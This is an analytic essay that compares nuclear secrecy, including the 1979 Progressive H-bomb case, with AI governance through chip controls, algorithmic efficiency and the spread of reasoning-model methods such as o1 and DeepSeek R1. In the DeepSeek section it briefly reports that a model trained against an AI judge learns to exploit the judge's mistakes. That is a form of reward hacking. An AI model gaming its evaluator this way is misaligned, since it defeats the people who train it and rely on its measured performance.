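Scientists published the basic facts about fission in 1939, and in October 1945 President Truman told Congress that the essential theory behind the bomb was already widely known. Politicians and journalists still often spoke as if the bomb had one secret that a spy could steal. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, later claimed that spies "stole the basic secrets of nuclear fission".

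Wellerstein's history undermines this way of thinking. He treats nuclear secrecy as a mixture of ideas, fears, activities and institutions that changed over time. In his interview with D'Agostino, he argues that written information is rarely enough to make a bomb without skilled people and an industry to use it. He says that access to such information seldom explains why some countries got the bomb and others failed, and that politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage usually explain more.

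A government that believes a weapon depends on a single secret is likely to rely too much on guarding it and to treat every leak as a catastrophe. Legislators made something like this mistake when they tightened the 1946 atomic energy bill after the Canadian spy scandal. They could not recover what the spies had already passed on, and secrecy at home did little to stop Soviet engineers from building plants.

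The hydrogen bomb fits Wellerstein's view less well, because one missing idea delayed several countries, though keeping it secret gained little besides time. Wellerstein also acknowledges that some technologies consist entirely of written information, and gives the example of a computer virus, whose code is the finished product. A trained AI model also consists almost entirely of written information.

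### *United States v. Progressive*

For decades American editors mostly cooperated with nuclear secrecy. In 1950 *Scientific American* changed an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb at the government's request, and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which opposed much nuclear secrecy, also censored itself on the subject in the 1950s. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, refused to do the same.

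The editors of The Progressive asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to look into the secrecy around weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and had no security clearance. He spent about six months reading published material, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, and visiting weapons plants with the permission of the Department of Energy. He interviewed employees at the plants, usually after telling them who he was and what he wanted. Some may have let classified information slip, but he never had access to secret documents. He pieced together the principle of the Teller–Ulam design and called his article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

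The editors sent drafts to outside readers. One reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who for years had challenged his students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, though none had succeeded. Rathjens phoned the editors to urge them not to publish, and when they refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy. On 27 February 1979 the magazine itself sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The editors declined, and on 8 March the government sued.

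### The government's claim and the injunction

American courts very rarely allow prior restraint, in which the government stops a publication in advance. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested an exception for information such as wartime troop movements. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Judge Robert Warren (1979) summarised both sides' arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The government claimed that it could suppress even information from public sources if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it in a way that would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It also said that the article contained some concepts that nobody had ever published. In a sworn statement supporting the government, Bethe said that Morland had described the weapon's essential design, which Bethe did not believe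 scientists outside the government programmes knew.

The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. Theodore Postol, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, said in a sworn statement that a competent physicist could work it out from Teller's encyclopedia article. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, also disputed the government's technical claims. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to promise not to publish what they learned. Their lawyers accepted them and so could not tell their clients what they heard in the closed hearings.

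Warren found that some of the article's concepts were not public. He thought it might help a medium-sized country to move faster and give it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also needs a large industry and skilled scientists. He noted that 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had the weapon. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those were historical and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing Restricted Data.

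He based his decision largely on what would happen if he was wrong. Stopping the article by mistake would seriously harm freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him, whereas allowing it by mistake might help to bring about a nuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He offered a panel of five mediators, but the parties did not reach agreement. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication while the case continued. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

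Warren weighed a definite loss of freedom against the worst possible result of publication, but he did not estimate how likely that result was. A judge could use the same reasoning to suppress almost any information with a conceivable link to nuclear war. But Warren had good reason to think that knowing which approach worked could save a country time, as the histories of reactors and the hydrogen bomb show.

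### Why the government dropped the case

Much of the press sided with the government, or feared that a defeat for the magazine would weaken everyone's right to publish. *The Washington Post* urged the magazine to give up. Other people soon made the injunction useless.

A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two Livermore reports with detailed information on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled in June that the mistake did not make the reports public. Meanwhile, scientists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that government witnesses had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was correct, which nobody could have learned from open sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, published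 it.

Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a letter to another senator, Charles Percy, describing what he had worked out from public sources. Hansen had earlier run a competition to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the department classified. The department classified his letter and obtained a court order to stop *The Daily Californian* from printing it. On 16 September 1979 another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it.

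The government then asked to end its cases, arguing that nothing was left to protect. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the episode.

The government's lawsuit drew attention to an article in a small magazine and indicated that its description was largely right. Saying nothing might have done less damage, since readers would then have had only the word of an author with little training in physics.

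### What the case left undecided

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make information secret from the moment it is created, and no court finally decided whether the government can stop someone from combining already public facts. Congress held hearings on the doctrine but did not change the law. The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged Warren to seek a settlement, has since called the doctrine "constitutionally questionable".

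Warren's opinion therefore remains the fullest judicial defence of this kind of restraint. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, says it still serves as a precedent for decisions about classified information. But its authority is limited, because it came from a single trial judge at a preliminary stage and does not bind other courts.

The government feared that hydrogen bombs would spread, but this has not clearly happened, since the later claims by India and North Korea remain in doubt. This is weak evidence that publication was harmless, because few countries have tried to build a hydrogen bomb and any help they got from the article would be hard to detect. But it suggests that the article did not remove a barrier that had been holding back many countries.

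### Delay and its price

Wellerstein considers delay the best argument for nuclear secrecy. If missing information makes a bomb slower or more expensive to build, diplomats have more time to prevent it. He calls the argument reasonable but says evidence for it is hard to find.

Estimates of what the Soviets gained from spying give a rough idea of how much tighter secrecy could have achieved. If spies saved them one to two years, then compartments that kept out every spy might have delayed the first Soviet test from 1949 to 1950 or 1951. Achieving that real delay would have required near-perfect security in an enormous project. The estimates also cover only one country, which had strong physicists. Secrecy may have held back weaker programmes for longer, though nobody has a comparable estimate for them.

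The harm done by secrecy is easier to document. D'Agostino's interview with Wellerstein describes one kind that builds up gradually. An official deciding whether to release a single technical fact usually sees only a small benefit, but can imagine a terrible result if the fact helps a hostile state or a terrorist. A release can't be undone, so it is sensible to wait. But after thousands of such decisions, the government has an enormous collection of secrets, most of them probably unimportant, and the public comes to believe that it cannot discuss nuclear weapons at all. Wellerstein thinks the public's ignorance helped the American stockpile grow far beyond what most people realised. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, on his book, concludes that secrecy has limited value against the spread of nuclear weapons and has stifled public debate.

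Officials also used secrecy to hide harm. After the Cold War, the government disclosed that it had never officially announced about 20% of its nuclear tests, and that researchers in the 1940s had conducted radiation experiments on people without their informed consent. Wilson notes that officials soon reversed this openness, citing the need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Secrecy may have harmed diplomacy too. In 1944 Niels Bohr argued for telling the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill rejected the idea. Soviet spies had already supplied much of the information, so the Allies had little to lose by telling the Soviets, as Ord observes, but they did not know that at the time. It is uncertain whether Bohr's plan would have prevented an arms race. But a delay is useful only if governments use it, and the four years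 of American monopoly passed without an agreement on international control.

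## Are AI chips like fissile material?

Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons to some extent, but for decades the larger obstacle was getting fissile material. Anyone who wants to slow the spread of dangerous AI in the same way needs something physical to control. The usual candidate is the specialised chip that developers use to train large models.

### Training compared with enrichment

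Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with that of AI models. Miners extract uranium ore, and a plant enriches the uranium, slightly for reactors or highly for bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which ends up below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products can do good or harm. Governments have recorded for decades who produces uranium, where it goes and how it is used. Sastry and colleagues find this encouraging and suggest tracking chips from the factory to the data centre.

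They give four reasons why compute suits this treatment better than data, algorithms or talent. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect, their owners can exclude other users, very few firms can make the chips, and compute is easy to measure. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, much as one can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, but nobody has a good unit for the skill of a research team.

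Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between AI chips and fissile material is inexact. Chips process data as centrifuges process uranium, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The trained model corresponds to enriched uranium, but it is a file that people can copy. Restricting chips is therefore more like restricting centrifuges than restricting uranium, and it does not control models that already exist.

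Advanced chips are easier to control than centrifuges in one respect, because they depend on equipment that almost nobody can make. Kemp argues that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge by itself.

### Who makes the chips and who owns them

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, depends on them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate rules on nuclear exports, oversees dual-use items that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues.

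Chip design is less concentrated than manufacturing. Sastry and colleagues put the American company Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at 65.5%, which is lower partly because the total includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google had about 22% of that total, and the Chinese company Huawei about 3%.

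Analysts measure the world's stock of AI chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the stock had passed 15 million by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a digest of its data, finds that capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

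The largest AI data centers have become very conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues used a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw a little over 25 megawatts, to illustrate the scale of an AI supercomputer. New Carlisle draws about forty times as much.

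A training run costs far less than the site that hosts it. Bengio and colleagues estimated the cost of building a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, while the largest sites cost tens of billions, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on plants. Sastry and colleagues calculate that if past trends continued, training one leading system in 2032 would cost about 2.2% of American GDP. They compare this with the annual cost of the Apollo programme, but it would be more than five times Apollo's peak share of GDP, based on the Congressional Research Service's figure. Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone would pay so much unless the returns were immense.

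### Property by property

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Mostly states, or firms under close state supervision | A few private firms, with a single supplier at some steps |
| Signs of its presence | Radiation, and the plants that make it | Power, cooling and buildings at large sites; little for small numbers of chips |
| Effect of use | A bomb uses up its material | Training leaves the chip ready for the next job |
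| Civilian demand | Large for reactor fuel, small for weapons-grade material | Very large, for the same chips that train the most capable models |
| Replacement | Stays usable for decades | Newer chips overtake it within a few years |

A state's stock of fissile material caps the number of bombs it can build, but a developer's stock of chips doesn't cap the number of models it can train, because chips can be reused. The same cluster can train one model this month and another the next, then run thousands of copies of either. A shortage of chips does limit how quickly a developer can work and how large a model it can train in a reasonable time.

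Civilian demand makes AI chips harder to restrict. The level of enrichment distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material, but nothing similar distinguishes chips by purpose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents in 2025 and used about half for research, including training, and the other half to serve around a billion users. Withholding those chips to prevent training would also cut off the service, so a government that wanted to preserve the service would have to allow the chips and check that nobody used them for training.

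The need to replace AI chips helps whoever controls their supply. AI companies buy new chips every few years to keep up, whereas plutonium made in the 1960s will still work in a bomb. By January 2026, most of Nvidia's AI revenue came from its newer B300 chip, and less than a tenth came from the H100, its leading chip two years before. A country cut off from new chips therefore falls further behind each year, even if it keeps all the chips it has. But old chips still compute as well as they ever did, so anyone satisfied with older capabilities can keep using them.

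Current methods detect the largest data centres well and smaller ones poorly. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large sites from satellite images and building permits, but its *Methodology* explains that researchers find the sites partly through company announcements, news reports, existing databases and social media. Most of the builders were not hiding their sites, so the method's success is little evidence that it would find one that a state tried to hide. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that Epoch's sites held only 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026, although the researchers had looked for the biggest first. Sastry and colleagues note that a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility. Chips also lack the radioactivity that helps customs officers find nuclear material and inspectors identify it. Even when a data centre is found, satellite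 images don't show what its computers are doing.

### The objection that AI has no plutonium

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, reject the whole approach in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They think plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition and that nothing in AI does.

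Chips are the part of AI most like fissile material, but Horowitz and Kahn expect a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States to control the supply chain only temporarily, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to build replacements. They also note reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and developers have commercial reasons to make their models widely available. If open models slightly behind the best ones are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less need to stockpile controlled chips.

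The evidence on replacement is less favourable to them so far. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Three years later, Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in a quarter, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Huawei is not the whole Chinese industry, and the comparison covers theoretical capacity, but a gap of more than twenty to one seems unlikely to close soon. Controls on chipmaking machines probably contribute to the gap, since a firm that cannot buy from ASML has to use older, much less efficient equipment.

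Smuggling is harder to judge, because Horowitz and Kahn give no quantities and there are no reports from the smugglers themselves. One percent of the world's stock in January 2026 was 150,000 H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, the largest AI data centre in the world had 100,000 in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. A buyer who obtained that one percent, and managed to bring the chips together, would therefore have had a machine that would have been the world's largest about a year earlier. It would still have been smaller than the largest site in January 2026, since the record has been doubling every seven months.

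Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls give a country "a window of time" before its competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, likewise suggest that controls may determine when, and to whom, a capability becomes available, but not whether it does. The two sides disagree less about what chip controls can do than about whether the delay is worth having. If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, the value of the delay depends on how governments and companies use it. They could, for example, repair vulnerable software before many attackers have the tools to exploit it.

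Fissile material does not fully pass Horowitz and Kahn's test either. The Soviet Union built a bomb although its rivals controlled most of the best uranium ore, and the centrifuge later made enrichment feasible for smaller states. The barrier to nuclear weapons has also been partial, and it has held this well partly because governments used the time it gave them for treaties, inspections and pressure.

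They also argue that nuclear weapons have a binary value, since even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This seems to strengthen the case for partial controls. A nuclear programme with 90% of the material for its first bomb has no bomb, and once it gets the rest, the control has failed. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips, however, stays weaker for as long as the shortage lasts. But the same reasoning implies that chip controls cannot prevent moderately capable systems from spreading, and some of those may still be dangerous.

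### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Better AI methods reduce the hardware needed for a given result, much as the centrifuge did for uranium enrichment. Researchers measure this by estimating how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same performance. Their estimates differ so widely that a chip control would remain effective for years on one estimate but only months on another.

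*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means falling by a factor of nearly 3 a year. The researchers used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on how well it predicted text from standard collections. They started with a scaling law, a formula that links a model's prediction error to its number of weights and the amount of text it learned from. They then assumed that better methods make every weight and every word worth a fixed percentage more each year, and found the percentage that best fitted the data.

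*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year. It combines the results of many tests into a single capability score, modeled as *k* times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term *b* for software quality. The value of *k*, which averaged 0.168, comes from Meta's Llama models, because each family used one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives the factor of about 6.

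That result is very sensitive to *k*. If extra compute helps less, better software must explain more of the improvement. The two older Llama families imply that efficiency multiplies by 5 and 4 each year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20. The full range is from 1, which would mean no progress in efficiency, to 50.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He took several scores on an index of AI capability and, for each one, drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted towards the lines he trusted more gives a factor of nearly 60. He expected a factor of about 20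 for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, while the MIRI figures include post-training, which has improved quickly since then. The MIRI researcher also measures catch-up, or how fast the cost of an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the outputs of the leader's model. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for chip controls, which are meant to keep existing capabilities from others, though it would be slower if followers had no leader to learn from.

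The MIRI figures also have the weakest basis. The estimates for individual scores range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times. A critic in the comments objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and that newer models do more of their computing when they answer questions, which a count of training compute leaves out. But when the researcher removed two models the critic suspected of distorting the result, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44. The critic also thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

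Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys these estimates and finds weaknesses in all of them. Companies seldom disclose training compute, so the data are thin, and most methods assume that every laboratory's software is equally good at any given time. The article's author, who worked on one of the earlier estimates, reports a criticism that progress could be up to nine times slower than that estimate suggested. His best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Other informed guesses are lower. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the rate at about 4 times a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

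### What the rates imply for a chip control

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The table shows how much it would take after three years at each rate. The last column gives the number of H100 chips that could complete the training in a month at their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, so the number of chips needed would be several times higher.

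| Fall in compute needed, per year | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | about 19,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | about 700 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 90 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² | about 5 |

The first run would need a cluster about as large as the 25-megawatt example from 2024, which would be hard to hide. If the hardware needed then fell by a factor of 3 each year, the same job would still need a sizeable computer room after three years. At a factor of 6 a year, it would need about a dozen ordinary eight-chip servers, and at a factor of 16, a single server. Satellites would not find either of these last two setups, even if the real server counts were five times as high.

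The delay from a partial control also depends on these rates. A rival limited to a tenth of the compute the leader has just used has to wait until the compute needed for the same result falls tenfold. That takes about two years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, 15 months at a factor of 6, and 10 months at a factor of 16. If the rival's stock of chips also grew at the world rate, by a factor of 3.3 each year, it would close the gap in about a year even at the slowest of the three rates.

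### Gains that appear only at large scale

These calculations assume that better algorithms help everyone equally, whatever their budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models. They compared a modern transformer with one that lacked most of the refinements made since 2017, and with an LSTM, the type of network that came before transformers.

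Gundlach and colleagues found that the refinements made little difference and helped about equally at every size they tested. The advantage of moving from LSTMs to transformers, however, grew with the amount of compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same result in the smaller experiments, and about 29 times as much in the larger ones. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2023, and adding estimates for other innovations, they put the total gain since 2012 at 3,360 times, but at perhaps 20 times for a developer with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount.

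The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data account for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have come from applying more compute to a few old ideas, which work better at larger scales.

The capability in the example stays fixed at a level that takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, so its developers already have the transformer's gains at that scale and need new ideas to save more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations whose benefit did not depend on scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023. If the next three years brought the same savings as those eleven, the requirement would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the figure in the table for a rate of 3. A chip control would then last much longer.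 Another invention as important as the transformer could lower the requirement far more, and nobody can predict when one will come.

A limit on compute might also delay the invention of better algorithms. An idea that works well only at large scale can look mediocre in a small experiment, so researchers without large clusters may never find out how good it is. Uranium enrichment was different, because engineers could test a better centrifuge on a single machine. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, whether from energy shortages, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They also conclude that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small developers have.

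The finding needs a good deal of caution because Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at budgets below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Epoch AI describes the extension to 10²³ as heroic. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data or post-training. Epoch AI suspects that data explain a large part of the progress, because capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Distillation can also reduce compute dramatically. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute.

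A rival that can train on the outputs of a leading model may therefore progress at roughly the faster rates in the table. A rival that has few chips and must discover everything itself may improve no more than threefold a year, and could improve much less. How long chip controls remain effective depends partly on how well developers guard their models.

Supporters of chip controls already plan for this erosion. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide ceiling on training compute. Because any fixed number would soon be out of date, they want experts to revise it regularly, using tests that show when a model has reached a known level of capability with less compute than before. But a ceiling that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold each year reaches 10²³ in a little over six years, and about 20 H100s could do that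 much computing in a month at their rated speed. By then the rule would apply to many universities and small companies. Limits on enrichment do not have this problem, because physics sets the share of uranium-235 that a bomb needs, and that share does not fall as engineers learn more.

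## How the knowledge to build capable AI is found and copied

Knowledge about how to train AI reaches competitors through published papers, training recipes that companies keep secret, the expertise of experienced researchers, and the weights of finished models, which are the product of all this knowledge. These forms spread by different routes and at very different speeds, so a government or company that wants to slow the spread has to deal with each one separately.

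### Ideas, recipes, skill and weights

Published ideas are available to everyone at once, but using them takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. It notes that even a rival that understood a new method instantly would have to train a new model, which might take three months. The leaders also read the academic literature, so publication helps them too.

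An unpublished recipe includes which data to use, how to order the stages of training and which settings to give the training program. It spreads through gossip, through staff who change jobs, and through outsiders who reconstruct it from hints. A few hints can be enough, as happened with AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers at first disclosed only the broad layout of the network. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

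Tacit knowledge matters in AI as it does in weapons design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on "taste", a sense of which problems are worth working on, which doctoral students pick up partly from their advisers' reactions. Taste is hard to steal by spying, but companies can acquire it by hiring researchers from their competitors. AI researchers change employers openly, whereas Cold War weapons designers could hardly go to work for the other side for better pay. The leading AI companies have an advantage in hiring because they pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even after allowing for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

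Weights spread fastest, because copying a file takes little time and no knowledge of how its makers trained the model.

### The scaling hypothesis

A rival gains more from a stolen idea if a lack of ideas is what holds it back. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* relates this to the scaling hypothesis, which holds that developers could produce AI that transforms society with existing techniques if they made their neural networks large enough. On this view, such AI does not exist yet because nobody has had both the hardware and the will to pay for it.

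If the hypothesis is true, stealing an abstract idea about algorithms would help a rival little, because the rival already has the ideas it needs. AI would then have no equivalent of the implosion design that Soviet spies obtained. If the hypothesis is false and progress depends on a missing insight, theft could matter a great deal, since simple, abstract ideas are the easiest to pass on.

The essay qualifies the first half of this argument. Even if scale decides everything, spies could usefully steal ideas about data or how to assemble enough computing power. Supporters of the hypothesis also admit that reproducing a large system takes a lot of adjustment and many small tricks. Spies can pass on such details too, as the atomic spies did.

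### Compute and ideas in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI argues that companies with more compute have an advantage in AI research. Most of the compute at AI companies goes into experiments, so a company with more of it can test more ideas. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Epoch AI expects the leaders to pull further ahead if they can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research.

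The evidence that ideas matter is that models trained with very different amounts of compute can perform about equally well. Epoch AI estimates training compute and combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 147. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, used perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 150. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148. The scores' margins of error overlap, so the three models are roughly level, although Grok 4 used over 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for the gap in compute to disappear.

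Better methods therefore seem to help followers cheaply match capabilities that others have already reached, but they have not yet let a company with few chips take the lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the index from 2023 to at least late 2025 came from the United States. That fits the argument that a lead depends on compute, though American companies also had more of the best-paid researchers.

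Reasoning models are hard to assign to either side of the debate over the scaling hypothesis. They depended on a new way of training, which critics can call the missing idea, and Epoch AI thinks it improved efficiency much more than most innovations do. But the results also got steadily better as developers put more compute into it, so supporters can call it another thing to scale. How competitors acquired the method is more informative than how it is classified.

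### What OpenAI's announcement gave away

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74%.

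Competitors learned from these scores that a large improvement was possible. They also learned roughly how to achieve it, because OpenAI said it had improved the chain of thought with reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a model for good outputs. Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more computing on each question. A company deciding whether to fund the approach could see that spending more on either would probably improve its results.

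OpenAI did not explain what it rewarded, which questions it used or how it adjusted o1's weights. It published a few sample chains of thought but hid the rest from users, who saw only summaries. Its reasons for hiding them included user experience, the wish to monitor unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train their models on o1's reasoning.

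### What DeepSeek had to find

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after the announcement. It published the weights and an account of the training, which appeared in *Nature* that September. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method, which DeepSeek first used on a trial model, R1-Zero.

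They started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a large model that had been through pre-training only. The training program gave it a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task with tests, and had it write 16 answers. A fixed rule rewarded each correct one. The program then compared every answer with the others in its group by computing

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

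Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits the size of each adjustment. Over 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of how to do this.

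If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than average and the program learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes answers correctly, just as a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. Guo and colleagues likewise think that pre-trained models already have much of the potential, and that drawing it out takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute.

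DeepSeek also had to discover what to avoid. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the researchers did not use a second AI model to judge the reasoning, because in large training runs the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also skipped the usual first step of training on human-written solutions, because they suspected this would limit what the model could find. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so they added more training stages to produce R1.

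Other companies also followed o1 within months. A writer at Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than these dates suggest. Even so, four months is short compared with the more than a year that most countries took to find the idea for the hydrogen bomb. DeepSeek also had a head start, because its researchers had published the group comparison in 2024.

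The second round of copying required no rediscovery, because DeepSeek had published a recipe that worked. After that, OpenAI's secrecy about its own recipe no longer held many people back. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

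### What remains disputed about R1

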